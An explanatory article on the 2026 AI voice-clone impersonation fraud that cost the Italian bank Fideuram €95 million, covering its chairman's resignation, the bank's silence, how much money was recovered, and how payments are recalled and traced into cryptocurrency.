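# The chairman's resignation and other consequences of the €95 million AI voice-clone fraud at Fideuram

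## What happened at Fideuram in February 2026?

In February 2026 fraudsters tricked Fideuram, an Italian private bank, into sending about €95 million to accounts abroad. They posed as two people the bank's chairman knew, the chief executive of its parent group and a prominent business lawyer, and according to press reports they used artificial intelligence to copy the lawyer's voice. More than half of the money has since been returned or is frozen in Portugal. The chairman, Paolo Molesini, resigned in March 2026, citing personal reasons. The fraud became public on 25 September 2026, when the Milan newspaper *Corriere della Sera* reported it.

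### The bank and the people

Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, manages about €450 billion in savings and investments for wealthy clients. Forbes Italia, in *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026), describes it as the country's leader in private banking. Il Post, in *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), compares the €450 billion with the nearly €100 million the fraudsters requested to explain why the request did not look outlandish. The comparison is loose, because the €450 billion is clients' wealth and the fraudsters were after cash from Fideuram's treasury, which handles the bank's own liquidity. Il Post argues more convincingly that sums of this size are normal in large international deals.

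Molesini was Fideuram's chairman (*presidente*), which meant he headed the board of directors while the chief executive ran the bank. In October 2004 he was already head of private banking at Banca Intesa, one of the two banks that later merged into Intesa Sanpaolo, according to an agency photo caption in il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026).

Carlo Messina is the chief executive of Intesa Sanpaolo, the group to which Fideuram belongs. The lawyer is the managing partner of the Italian practice of A&O Shearman, an international firm formed by the merger of Allen & Overy and Shearman & Sterling. Molesini knew him personally. The real lawyer knew nothing about the affair, as il Giornale reported in *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). Fideuram's head of finance, who was also responsible for the treasury, arranged the transfers when the chairman asked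 for them.

### Executive impersonation and voice cloning

The crime is a case of executive impersonation fraud, or "CEO fraud", in which someone poses as a senior manager or adviser to get a company's staff to send money. Il Post distinguishes between social engineering, which means building a story so credible that the victim carries out the harmful act willingly, and spoofing, which means disguising who is calling or writing. Neither requires a break-in, and il Giornale points out that the fraudsters didn't need to breach any of Fideuram's computer systems. The usual target is an employee who hesitates to question the boss, but at Fideuram the fraudsters first targeted the chairman, impersonating someone above him in the group.

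Voice cloning uses AI to produce speech that sounds like a particular real person. The software learns from recordings how the person speaks and can then say any sentence in that voice. Il Post notes that recordings of people with a public role are easy to find because their interviews, conference talks and company videos are online. On a live call, a fraudster can either speak while the software converts his voice or type answers for it to read aloud. The reports on Fideuram do not specify which method the fraudsters used. In 2025, fraudsters had already used voice cloning to mimic a government minister and persuade the Italian businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad.

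### From the first message to the last transfer

The evidence for the events of February comes from press reports and from the seizure decree a Milan judge used to freeze money in Portugal in May 2026. Many Italian outlets repeat *Corriere della Sera*'s reconstruction. Reuters gives much the same account in *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter.

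The fullest summary of the decree is in Williams (2026), *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp*, an article on the website The Vermilion. It calls for some care because its English reads like a translation from Italian. For example, it describes the lost millions as "missing from the appeal", a literal translation of an Italian idiom meaning "unaccounted for". Other outlets support several of its details. La Stampa, in *Banche, truffa con l'Ai*, gives the same dates, 23 to 25 February, and the same missing sum of €39.5 million. Il Giornale gives about the same amount frozen in Portugal and the same age and nationality for the man under investigation. However, Reuters and several Italian outlets put the missing sum lower, at about €36 million. Williams is the only source for the unfamiliar phone number, the forged power of attorney, the count of eleven payment instructions and the message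 to the head of finance.

The deception began on Monday 23 February, when Molesini received a WhatsApp message from someone claiming to be Messina. The number was not the one Molesini had for Messina. According to Williams, the chairman noticed the difference, but the sender's familiar tone and the things he referred to convinced him. The impostor wrote about the urgent acquisition of an international bank. He said the deal had to stay secret and go through Fideuram, because a leak would wreck it.

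*Corriere* describes the pretext slightly differently. In its version, Intesa had a financial operation abroad that it did not want to lose, but technical problems kept it from making the payments itself, so the money had to come from Fideuram's treasury. The two versions are compatible, and either explains the oddest part of the request, that a group as large as Intesa needed its subsidiary's cash to close a deal. Secrecy also helped the fraudsters because a chairman who believes that a leak could sink an acquisition has a motive not to mention it to colleagues, the people most likely to spot the lie.

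According to *Corriere* and Reuters, the false lawyer then telephoned Molesini, who believed he was hearing a man he knew. The caller backed up the instruction and offered to act as intermediary. In Williams's account of the decree, the false lawyer asked Molesini to sign a confidentiality agreement, then sent him a power of attorney that appeared to carry the signatures of Intesa's top management, followed by eleven payment instructions on the law firm's headed paper. *Corriere* mentions emails that seemed to come from the firm and listed the companies and accounts to pay, which are presumably the same instructions. Real acquisitions generate this kind of paperwork, and someone who had spent decades in banking would have found its absence stranger.

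As chairman, Molesini could ask for payments, but the head of finance had to arrange them, and he might have balked at a sudden order to send tens of millions to companies abroad. Before Molesini contacted him, the head of finance also received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief executive, who told him to expect a request from Molesini for urgent and confidential transfers. (Williams writes only "the CEO of the company", which could mean Messina or the chief executive of Fideuram itself.) When Molesini's request matched the message, the head of finance took this as confirmation.

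The chairman, Molesini, and the head of finance each had a message from an impostor, and each could take the other's behaviour as a sign that his own message was real. If the head of finance had checked whether the request came from Molesini, he would have found that it did, because the chairman was passing on a false order in good faith. A call to the real chief executive, on a number already on file, could have exposed the fraud.

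*Corriere* and Reuters give a simpler account, in which the chairman told the finance department to pay and it paid. The difference affects how one sees the head of finance. In their account he followed an instruction from his bank's chairman, while in the decree's account the fraudsters had also deceived him directly, and he had what looked like a second, separate authority for the payments.

The first transfer left on the same Monday as the first message. If the order of events is right, the approach to the chairman, the false lawyer's first moves and the message to the head of finance all happened within that working day. Six more transfers followed on Tuesday and four on Wednesday 25 February, to companies with accounts in Portugal and Hong Kong. The eleven transfers totalled €95.18 million. Forbes Italia reports that the money vanished within a few hours, but this does not fit the decree's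 dates. The deception had to hold for about two days, including two nights when either man could have reconsidered. It ended on the Wednesday, when the Portuguese bank BPI warned Fideuram that the payments looked suspicious and Fideuram's own checks then uncovered the fraud.

The fraudsters had prepared well. They knew which lawyer the chairman would trust, who arranged payments at Fideuram and how to reach both men on WhatsApp. Williams says that fraud rings in general trade data, skills and tools on criminal markets, some of them on the dark web, but this does not establish where these fraudsters got their information.

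### How firm is the evidence for the AI voice?

The claim that the fraudsters cloned the lawyer's voice appears in nearly all the coverage, but it comes from few independent sources. Sky TG24, in *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e voce replicata con Ia* (2026), attributes it to *Corriere*, as do Il Post and il Giornale. Reuters reported separately that two sources said the callers used AI to replicate the lawyer's voice. Because those sources are anonymous, outsiders can't tell whether they are the same people who spoke to *Corriere*.

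Some outlets report that the cloned voice was that of Intesa's chief executive, Messina, rather than the lawyer's. Il Fatto Quotidiano ran the headline *Voce falsa dell'AD di Intesa con l'IA* (2026), "False voice of Intesa's chief executive with AI". But the newspaper's own summary of the article says that someone posing as Messina deceived the chairman on WhatsApp, and both Forbes Italia and Williams describe that message as written. The headline most likely combined two separate elements, a typed message in Messina's name and a telephone call in the lawyer's voice. Reuters' sources specifically identify the voice as the lawyer's, and their account is better supported.

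It is unclear whether the seizure decree mentions a cloned voice. In summarizing the decree, Williams describes the false lawyer "contacting" the chairman and sending documents, but mentions no telephone call or synthetic voice. The article's opening lines refer to "other contacts on WhatsApp". The summary may have left out the cloning, so this does not show that the judge had no evidence of it. The omission is still surprising, because the article presents the case as a combination of social engineering and new technologies, and a cloned voice would have been its best example.

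The voice at Fideuram was probably an AI clone, but the public evidence for this is second-hand. None of these reports mentions a recording of the call or a forensic analysis of one. They do say that the voice convinced a man who knew the lawyer, and that the lawyer had not made the call. Cloning would explain both facts, but so would a good human mimic, since the conversation was by telephone and the listener already expected to hear from a lawyer about the deal. Cloning is more plausible, given how easy it has become. According to il Giornale, Milan prosecutors are investigating two other bank frauds in which cloned voices play a central part, one involving about €24 million and the other about €2 million, but have so far found no link between the cases.

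Much of the fraud also did not depend on AI. The fraudsters sent written messages to the chairman and the head of finance, and they used forged documents. Reuters calls the case an "AI messaging scam" in its headline and writes that fraudsters used AI to impersonate senior executives, but the only specific use of AI it describes is the copy of the lawyer's voice. If the call took place as *Corriere* describes it, the voice mattered at one important point, when Molesini had a request from an unfamiliar number and got his first chance to judge a live person. Il Post recalls a similar case in Hong Kong in 2024, in which an employee was suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction until he joined a video conference with a fake finance chief. His company lost $25 million. In both cases the request came in a written message, and the imitation of a familiar person helped to make it believable.

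### Timeline

The entry for June comes from the bank's half-year report. Zazoom's *Truffato l’ex presidente di Fideuram Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* (2026), a digest of an article in the newspaper *La Verità*, reports that the bank made a provision of €38 million, which is money set aside for an expected loss. The bank entered it under charges unrelated to ordinary operations, a line that stood at zero a year earlier.

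| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February | A false Carlo Messina writes to the chairman; the first transfer leaves the same day | Williams |
| 24 February | Six more transfers leave | Williams |
| 25 February | The last four transfers leave; BPI alerts Fideuram | Williams |
| 12 March | Molesini resigns as chairman, citing personal reasons | il Giornale |
| May | A Milan judge signs the seizure decree, which freezes €13 million in Portugal | il Giornale |
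| 30 June | Closing date of the half-year accounts with the €38 million provision | Zazoom |
| 25 September | *Corriere della Sera* discloses the fraud; Intesa and Fideuram decline to comment | Reuters |

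## Was the chairman dismissed, and what has the bank said?

No public record shows that Intesa or Fideuram dismissed Paolo Molesini. He resigned on 12 March 2026, fifteen days after the last transfer left the bank, and the official statement cited only personal reasons. The timing makes a connection with the fraud likely. But nobody has said publicly whether he chose to leave or Intesa asked him to, and under Italian company law such a request can easily stay private. When the story broke in September, Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment.

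### The resignation and the succession

Il Giornale, citing *Corriere della Sera*, gives the date of the resignation and quotes the official statement's phrase *ragioni personali* ("personal reasons"). Il Post describes the reasons as unspecified, and Reuters reports that Fideuram gave no further explanation at the time. None of the three mentions a severance payment, though there may have been one. It would be hard to spot, because Fideuram has no listed shares of its own and EU rules require banks to publish severance for senior staff mostly as totals.

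Molesini had spent most of his working life in or near the group. *Paolo Molesini*, a profile published by the alumni association of Ca' Foscari, his old university in Venice, says he began in consulting, then moved to a joint venture between the insurer Fondiaria and Sanpaolo, one of the banks that later merged into Intesa Sanpaolo. He rose to managing director of Sanpaolo's life insurance company, worked at the bank Monte dei Paschi from 2001 to 2003, and ran Intesa's private banking business from 2004 to 2015. According to the business news site FIRSTonline, he was Fideuram's chief executive and general manager from 2015 to 2020 and became its chairman in February 2020. He also chaired two related companies, Intesa Sanpaolo Private Banking and Sanpaolo Invest.

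Molesini had run Fideuram himself for five years, and its staff were probably used to taking instructions from him. This helps to explain why the finance department acted on his word in February.

Molesini probably left about a year before his term was due to end. FIRSTonline reported that the board elected by Fideuram's shareholders in 2018 would serve for three years, from 2018 to 2020. If the bank kept to three-year terms, the next boards covered 2021 to 2023 and 2024 to 2026, and Molesini could have stayed until spring 2027. These dates fit an announcement by Intesa Sanpaolo (2024), which confirmed him as chairman and named Lino Mainolfi as Fideuram's new chief executive in April of that year.

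Paolo Grandi succeeded Molesini as chairman. The trade publication FundsPeople reported the appointment in a headline on an undated news page, whose other items suggest a date in mid-April 2026, about a month after the resignation. Grandi had also been chairman under the board elected in 2018, when Molesini was chief executive, and Molesini presumably replaced him on becoming chairman in 2020. In between, Grandi was a senior figure at the parent company, Intesa. International Adviser's report on a reshuffle of Intesa's top management quotes Carlo Messina offering "heartfelt thanks" to Grandi and three colleagues, apparently because they were leaving their posts.

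The return of a former chairman is only weak evidence about why the post fell vacant. An owner who needed a replacement quickly and wanted someone who already knew the bank would probably make that choice, but it would also be reasonable after an ordinary retirement.

### Where the claim of a dismissal comes from

The American technology site TechSpot wrote on 28 September 2026, three days after the disclosure, that Molesini "lost his high-paying position due to an AI-based scam". The opening lines of its article, *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message*, cite "sources familiar with the matter" and present the case as part of a trend in which "high profile executives are losing their jobs".

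TechSpot's sources are the two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, whose article TechSpot links. In that article, they describe the fraud, the recovery of the money and the state of the investigation, but don't comment on why Molesini left. Reuters reports the resignation and the stated personal reasons in its own words, without connecting the resignation to the fraud. TechSpot added that connection and attributed it to the sources, though they don't make it in their published remarks.

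Further down, TechSpot is much more careful. It reports that Molesini resigned in March without a specific explanation, and suggests that the fraud "might explain" why he left. The two passages conflict on how much is known, and only the cautious one fits the Reuters article. The stronger sentence is also the page's description, which search engines and social networks often display beneath a link, so people who never open the article are likely to see the claim without the qualification.

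TechSpot also went further than Reuters in describing the call. Reuters wrote that the callers used AI to replicate the lawyer's voice, so the speaker could have been a person using voice-conversion software. TechSpot wrote that "there were no humans behind the call". It also used the phrase "high-paying", but neither article gives a figure for what Molesini earned.

The word "lost" is also ambiguous. A man who resigns under pressure has in some sense lost his job, and many readers would call that a dismissal. In company law, resignation and dismissal are clearly distinct, and which one occurred determines what information becomes public.

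### How a director leaves an Italian company

A chairman holds an office rather than an ordinary job. Shareholders elect the directors, and then either the shareholders or the board chooses a director as chairman. The Intesa group has used both methods. Fideuram's board chose Grandi in 2018, immediately after the shareholders' meeting that elected it. At Eurizon, the group's asset management company, the shareholders' meeting on 30 March 2026 made Gregorio De Felice both a director and chairman. Intesa was the only shareholder voting (Eurizon, 2026).

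Directors usually leave when their term expires. Under Article 2383 of the Italian Civil Code, a director serves for at most three financial years, and the term ends at the meeting that approves the accounts for the last of them. Shareholders can then re-elect or replace the director without giving a reason. For Molesini, that meeting was probably a year away.

Shareholders can also vote to remove a director at any time before that. They don't need a reason, but a director removed without "just cause" (*giusta causa*) can claim damages, which usually correspond to the pay he would have received for the rest of his term. Just cause includes serious breaches of duty and, more broadly, events that destroy the trust the appointment depends on.

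It is unclear how a court would have classified Molesini's conduct. Intesa could have argued that a banker of his experience should not have initiated transfers of tens of millions of euros because of a WhatsApp message from a number he didn't recognise. He could have replied that he was the victim of a careful crime, had heard what seemed to be the voice of a lawyer he knew, and that Fideuram's own procedures hadn't stopped any of the eleven payments. With about a year of his term left, the damages would have been trivial compared with €95 million. Publicity would have been a bigger problem, because a contested removal could have ended in court, with both sides describing the fraud in detail.

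A resignation avoids all this. Under Article 2385 of the Civil Code, a director resigns by writing to the board and to the chairman of the statutory auditors, the body that supervises an Italian company's management. The resignation takes effect immediately if a majority of the directors remain in office. The director doesn't have to give a reason. The company has thirty days to enter the departure in the public companies register, where an outsider can see that he has left and when, but not what anyone said to him beforehand.

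A request to resign needs no formal step. Intesa owns Fideuram, so a conversation between someone at the parent company and the chairman would have been enough. Both sides would have had reason to prefer this to a vote, because the chairman would keep his reputation and the owner wouldn't have to prove just cause. No minority shareholders were there to ask questions. Directors who are asked to leave typically cite "personal reasons", but so do directors who are ill, tired or needed at home, so an outsider can't tell from the phrase alone which kind of resignation this was.

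### Did he leave because of the fraud?

The best evidence that Molesini's resignation was connected to the fraud is its timing. He had been chairman for roughly 2,200 days. If his departure was unrelated to the fraud and equally likely to fall on any of those days, the chance of it falling in the fifteen days after the last transfer was below one in a hundred. This calculation is crude because resignations aren't spread evenly over the year, and spring, when companies approve their accounts and hold their annual meetings, is a natural time for leadership changes. But even if a resignation were three times as likely in March as in an average month, this timing would still be unlikely.

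Two other details support this. The payments had gone out at his request. He also appears to have left mid-term, and the accounts of his departure mention no retirement plan or new post.

This makes it probable that the fraud contributed to his leaving, but the short statement and its timing are consistent with three explanations of how. Molesini may have decided that he could no longer chair a bank that had just lost so much money through his mistake. Intesa may have told him so. Or he may already have been thinking of retirement, since the Ca' Foscari profile gives his age as 60 at some point after he became chairman, and the fraud may only have brought the date forward.

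The bank's later treatment of Molesini doesn't show which of these possibilities is true either. According to il Giornale, Fideuram appears to have taken no action against him, and he is not under investigation. This could mean the bank regards him as a victim and never pushed him out. But a bank that had quietly obtained his resignation would also have little reason to start a public quarrel with him, at least while it was still trying to recover the money.

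Private documents may hold better evidence. The minutes of the board meetings in late February and March should record when the directors learned of the fraud and how they discussed the chairman's position. His resignation letter might give a fuller explanation than the two words the press has quoted, and a severance agreement, if he signed one, would show whether he and the bank had negotiated. It would also help to know whether he gave up his other posts at the same time. The Querini Stampalia Foundation's *A Transparent Fondazione* lists him as president of that Venetian cultural institution. If he stayed on there after March, ill health would be a less likely explanation for his leaving the bank, but the page is undated and may predate the fraud.

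### Six months of silence

More than six months passed between the resignation and *Corriere*'s article on 25 September. Fideuram had alerted banks and authorities in several countries and filed a criminal complaint in Milan, but it did not tell the public about the fraud during those months. Its managers and those of its parent continued to make statements about other subjects.

On 15 April, around the time of Grandi's appointment, Intesa Sanpaolo (2026) published an announcement headed "Intesa Sanpaolo strengthens its Wealth Management Division governance". Its contents do not support reading it as a response to the fraud, although the heading sounds like one in hindsight. The division, which includes Fideuram, was setting up two new coordination units, one for digital platforms and one for expansion abroad. Tommaso Corcos, the head of the division, linked the changes to the business plan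 the group had presented in February. The announcement does not mention payments, the treasury, the fraud or the change of chairman.

On 17 August Mainolfi, Fideuram's chief executive, said the first-half figures confirmed the solidity of the bank's model and the trust of clients and professionals, according to the news agency report *Fideuram* (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor). Clients had brought in more than €8.7 billion of net new money in six months, and the group's private banking division had earned a net profit of €868 million. Fideuram's accounts for the half-year included the €38 million provision, but Mainolfi's published remarks do not mention it. The public did not yet know about the fraud, so his figures also can't reflect clients' opinion of how the bank handled it.

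On 11 September, two weeks before *Corriere* published its story, Fideuram launched an advertising campaign with the ballet dancer Roberto Bolle. Nicau Castanho (2026), in *Fideuram, Roberto Bolle protagonista della nuova campagna istituzionale*, quotes Mainolfi as saying that Bolle and the bank share values such as professionalism and "cura di ogni dettaglio" (attention to every detail).

None of these statements appears to have been false, and a bank in Fideuram's position had legitimate reasons to keep quiet. Investigators were still trying to trace and freeze money abroad. Italian law also restricts what people may reveal about the early stages of a criminal investigation, although it would not have stopped the bank from acknowledging that a fraud had taken place. As a listed company, Intesa must promptly publish information likely to have a significant effect on its share price. A loss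 of about €36 million to €40 million probably fell below that threshold, since one of Intesa's divisions earned €868 million in half a year.

The bank also had a commercial motive to stay silent. Wealthy clients trust a private bank's judgement with their money, and the news that Fideuram had lost €95 million from its own treasury to a false message and a telephone call was bound to embarrass it. The available statements do not show how much this mattered compared with the needs of the investigation. By May a Portuguese bank had flagged the payments and a judge had frozen part of the money, so the fraudsters must soon have known that Fideuram had discovered the fraud. Silence could still have protected particular leads, but it could no longer hide the inquiry from them.

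The bank said little more after the disclosure. Intesa and Fideuram gave Reuters no comment on 25 September, and TechSpot's article three days later contains no new statement from either. Press accounts from those days do not quote Molesini or Grandi, and they include no comment from Messina on the fraud. The public account is therefore based on unnamed sources and court documents, and the bank has neither confirmed nor corrected it.

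### The head of finance and other staff

Nothing in the published accounts shows what happened to the head of finance. Reuters' sources said no Fideuram executive was under investigation, which presumably includes him, but the bank could still have disciplined him.

The wording of the Italian reports faintly suggests that the head of finance did not leave as visibly as Molesini did. Il Post calls Molesini the "then" chairman and il Giornale describes him as chairman "at the time", while both refer to the head of finance simply by his title. The reporters may equally have had no information about the head of finance, so this is weak evidence.

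His legal position also differs from Molesini's, because a head of finance is normally an employee. An Italian employer who wants to discipline an employee has to put the accusation in writing and let him answer it. The employer doesn't publish the resulting documents, and outsiders usually learn the outcome only if the employee goes to court. The bank could have disciplined him, moved him to another post or decided that he had done nothing wrong without announcing it.

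The reports also do not establish how many treasury staff carried out his instructions for the eleven payments, whether any of them objected, or whether the bank took action against anyone. Mainolfi was still speaking as Fideuram's chief executive in September, and Reuters still described Messina as chief executive of Intesa on the day of the disclosure. Molesini's departure is the only one reported.

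## How much of the €95 million has been recovered?

Fideuram has got back €42.6 million, all of it from Hong Kong. Another €13.1 million is frozen in Portugal, and about €39.5 million is missing. These figures come from the May seizure decree, though several newspapers put the missing sum at €36 million. Press reports usually count the frozen money as "recovered", which raises the recovered share from 45% to 58% of what Fideuram sent.

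### The figures in the seizure decree

Williams breaks the decree's total down by day. On Monday 23 February, Fideuram sent €4.98 million to Vertentarticulada, a Portuguese company with an account at Banco BPI. On Tuesday it made six transfers to other Portuguese companies. On Wednesday it made four transfers totalling €42.565 million to Goldspring, a company with an account at the Bank of China in Hong Kong.

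Williams does not give Tuesday's amount, but subtracting Monday's and Wednesday's transfers from the total of €95.18 million leaves €47.635 million. The average transfer grew each day, from €5 million on Monday to €7.9 million on Tuesday and €10.6 million on Wednesday. This would be consistent with testing a smaller payment first, as fraudsters often do.

Monday's and Tuesday's transfers add up to €52.615 million, all of it for Portuguese companies.

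| Destination | Transfers | Sent | Returned | Frozen | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal (23 and 24 February) | 7 | €52.615m | 0 | €13.1m | €39.515m |
| Hong Kong (25 February) | 4 | €42.565m | €42.565m | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | €95.18m | €42.565m | €13.1m | €39.515m |

On these figures, all the missing money went through Portugal, and three quarters of what Fideuram sent there is missing. Most of the missing money must have come from Tuesday's transfers. Even if the fraudsters emptied Vertentarticulada's account, they would have taken only €4.98 million from it, so at least €34.5 million of Tuesday's money is missing. The frozen sum is about €8.1 million larger than Monday's transfer, so at least one of Tuesday's recipients probably also had an account at BPI.

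No other outlet has published the individual amounts, but they are consistent with other reports. *Il Giornale* reports that more than €40 million was blocked in China. Subtracting the individual amounts from the total leaves €39.5 million, the same figure that *La Stampa* printed four days before Williams's article appeared. An error in one of the larger amounts would probably have given a different result. Zazoom Social News' *Una telefonata dall'ad di Intesa* (2026), a digest of an article in *Il Fatto Quotidiano*, describes the decree as a five-page document and puts the loss at €39 million.

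There is less evidence on whether the Hong Kong money has been returned. Williams reports that the bank got it back, whereas il Giornale writes only that Fideuram had it blocked. A block normally comes before a repayment, so both accounts can be true. Reuters' sources describe the money as recovered, but they also use that word for the money frozen in Portugal. If the €42.565 million were still in Hong Kong, Fideuram would have almost nothing back.

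### Did most of the money go to China?

The decree's figures show that Portuguese companies received seven of the eleven transfers and 55% of the money. The other four transfers, worth 45%, went to Hong Kong. Williams's breakdown lists nothing sent to mainland China. These figures do not support Reuters's report that the transfers went mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong. Il Giornale and Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) give the same destinations as Reuters.

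The three reports appeared within a day of each other, and two of them rely on *Corriere della Sera*, so all three may come from one loose description. That description may have arisen because Goldspring was probably the largest single recipient and its bank has "China" in its name. Some of the money sent to Portugal may also have moved on to Chinese accounts, but the only onward route made public runs through Europe and Canada. The Portuguese press paid more attention to Portugal's part in the fraud. Laranjeira (2026) stated in the headline of *Uma mensagem de WhatsApp, uma voz clonada e 95 milhões de euros* that the fraud had passed through Portugal.

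The error is misleading because it suggests that the missing money is in China, beyond the reach of European courts. According to the decree's figures, Fideuram recovered all the money it sent to Hong Kong. The money it lost went to another EU country, with the same currency and a shared system for enforcing court orders.

### Why the published totals disagree

Reuters reports that about €53 million has been recovered and €36 million is missing, which leaves about €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. Il Giornale reports €59 million recovered and €36 million missing, which adds up to €95 million. But the only recoveries it describes are the €13 million in Portugal and the "over 40 million" in China, which total little more than Reuters' €53 million. The €59 million figure probably comes from subtracting €36 million from €95 million.

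A second *Corriere* article, from its Milan edition, helps explain the lower figure. According to Zazoom Social News' *Truffa Fideuram indagato un 48enne israeliano* (2026), which reproduces the article's opening, the investigators and the bank recovered mainly two sums, of €40 million and €13 million. These are evidently the decree's €42.565 million and €13.1 million, rounded down. Using the exact amounts instead raises Reuters' recovered total by €2.7 million. The other €3.5 million of the gap is the difference between €36 million and €39.5 million missing, which is too large to be rounding.

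| Source | Returned or frozen | Missing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, from the decree | €55.7m | €39.5m | €95.2m |
| Reuters | €53m | €36m | €89m |
| il Giornale | €59m | €36m | €95m |

Fideuram may have recovered another €3.5 million between May, when the judge signed the decree, and September, when the reports appeared. *Corriere*'s word "mainly" is consistent with smaller recoveries, but nobody has described one.

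Alternatively, €36 million may be the sum that investigators cannot trace, rather than the sum the bank has not recovered. *Corriere* reports that investigators followed €4 million through several countries to two Bitcoin wallets. Subtracting that from €39.5 million leaves €35.5 million, close to the commonly reported €36 million and to the €35 million in *il Giornale*'s subheading. Reuters and Sky TG24 describe the €36 million as still untraced. The match is suggestive, but it could be a coincidence because the figures are heavily rounded.

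The Italian news agency Ansa published both figures on 25 September. Its article *L'ex capo di Fideuram truffato con whatsApp e Ia, spariti 36 milioni* gives €36 million in the headline. A second Ansa headline, reproduced by Zazoom, gives €39.5 million and mentions a person under investigation. This suggests that Ansa first used *Corriere*'s figure and changed it after seeing the decree. The higher figure is better documented, at least as the figure for May.

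In October, Whale Alert's *Fideuram says impersonation scam moved €95M overseas* (2026), a summary of a Crypto News story, still gave roughly €55 million recovered and €39.5 million missing. The headline cites Fideuram, but the text attributes these numbers to the authorities, not the bank.

### How a bank recalls a payment

Once money sent abroad has reached the recipient's account, the sending bank can only ask for it back. The bank normally sends the payment instruction through Swift, the messaging network that connects banks, and each bank in the chain then debits one account and credits the next. The payment is complete when the last bank credits its customer.

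The sending bank tries to recall the money with a cancellation request, which quotes the payment's unique reference and gives fraud as the reason. Swift also has a service that uses the reference to find the payment and alert the bank currently handling it. If the money is still in transit, that bank can stop it. If the money has already reached the customer's account, the receiving bank can hold what is left while it examines the request. Depending on the country and its contract with the customer, the bank may need the customer's consent or a legal order before it takes the money out. Under the rules for ordinary euro transfers in Europe, it has up to 15 working days to answer. It then either returns the money as a new payment or refuses, often because the account is empty.

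Hours matter because the request can recover only money still in the account. Someone who controls the account can send the balance on by instant euro transfer, which takes about ten seconds at any time of day. The victim's bank then has to send a new request to the next bank, and if the fraudsters have split the money among five accounts, it needs five requests. But BusinessOnline's *Da 1.260 euro spariti a conto ripristinato in 40 minuti* (2026) describes a case in Morbegno, in northern Italy, in which a false plea for help on WhatsApp led to an instant transfer of €1,260, and the banks worked together to restore the account within forty minutes.

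Fideuram's transfers fit this pattern. When BPI raised the alarm on Wednesday, the fraudsters had had up to two days to move Monday's money and about one day to move Tuesday's, but Fideuram had sent the Hong Kong transfers only that day. Hong Kong is seven hours ahead of Milan in February, so a payment sent after late morning would have arrived when offices there were closing or closed. Goldspring might then have been unable to use the money before Thursday. This is conjecture, because nobody has published what time the transfers were made, but it would explain why Fideuram recovered the money it sent to Hong Kong.

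Il Giornale reports that Fideuram blocked the money in China through the channels banks use to cooperate internationally, while Reuters' sources credit cooperation between the authorities in China, Portugal and Italy. Both could be right, since a bank and the police can make requests at the same time. For example, Hong Kong's police can tell a bank that they do not consent to a customer moving suspected proceeds of crime, which in practice freezes the account while the banks deal with the recall.

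### The frozen money in Portugal

The €13.1 million at BPI seems to have been frozen in two ways. Williams describes it as "administratively blocked", and il Giornale reports that the Milan judge's decree froze it in May. An administrative block is temporary. Under Portuguese anti-money-laundering law, a bank can hold back a suspicious transaction and prosecutors can suspend it, but a court has to confirm the suspension. The Milan decree is a preventive seizure (*sequestro preventivo*), which an Italian judge can order long before a trial to stop anyone from spending or moving the suspected proceeds of a crime.

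An Italian judge's order to a Portuguese bank has to go through the Portuguese authorities. Under a 2018 EU regulation, the Italian authorities send a standard certificate to their Portuguese counterparts, who must enforce the order unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. If the certificate asks for immediate action, the Portuguese authorities have 48 hours to decide and another 48 to act on their decision.

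Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, often helps with such cases. Each member state has a desk at its headquarters in The Hague. The Italian and Portuguese desks can find the right authority, check that the paperwork meets its requirements and agree how to divide the work if both countries have opened investigations. Eurojust cannot freeze an account itself. Reuters' sources mention cooperation between the authorities without saying which channel they used, so Eurojust's involvement in the Fideuram case is plausible but unconfirmed.

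Fideuram can't use the frozen money, and the freeze alone doesn't entitle the bank to it. The EU regulation allows the country holding the money to return it to a victim once the country that ordered the freeze has decided it should be returned. The victim's ownership must be uncontested, the holding country must not need the money as evidence, and the return must not harm other people's rights. Ownership could be contested because money in a bank account mixes with whatever else is there. The company that received the money could claim it was payment for real business, although a front company would struggle to prove this. Another victim who had paid into the same account would have a better argument.

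If Fideuram gets all the frozen money, it will have €55.7 million back. If it gets none, its loss will be €52.6 million.

### The trail into cryptocurrency

*Corriere*'s Milan article, as reproduced by Zazoom Social News, gives the most detailed public account of what happened to the missing money. Investigators traced about €4 million through accounts in Malta, then Luxembourg and the Netherlands, then through a Canadian money-transfer platform and finally to two Bitcoin wallets.

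The headline applies this route to all "the money". Zazoom Social News' *Frode da 95 milioni a Fideuram indagato un 48enne israeliano* (2026) does the same, reporting that the funds passed through Malta and the Netherlands before someone converted them into Bitcoin. It appeared about two hours after the digest of *Corriere*'s article and may repeat it. The text of *Corriere*'s article ties the route to the €4 million, only about a tenth of what is missing. The rest may have travelled the same way, but the published evidence does not establish this. Il Giornale, however, reports that the whole €36 million has already become bitcoin.

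Passing money through several countries slows investigators even before any of it is converted to cryptocurrency. They need records from each bank and payment company, and each may be under a different authority. One institution's records often show only which institution to ask next.

Converting the money into bitcoin makes recovery harder still, because there is no longer a bank that can be asked to freeze or return it. Bitcoin's owner controls it with a private key, a secret number that authorises payments. Once the network has confirmed a payment, nobody can reverse it, and no company can cancel the coins. The companies that issue the largest dollar-linked cryptocurrencies can block individual wallets and have done so at the request of the police, so the chances of recovery depend partly on which currency the fraudsters chose and whether they kept it.

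Every Bitcoin payment appears in a public ledger, so investigators can follow coins from one wallet to the next without anyone's permission. The ledger does not name the wallets' owners, so investigators look for coins that reach a business that knows its customers, usually an exchange where people trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money. They can then ask the business for the customer's identity and, if the coins are still there, have them frozen. Criminals try to prevent tracing by using services that mix many people's coins together or by swapping one cryptocurrency for another.

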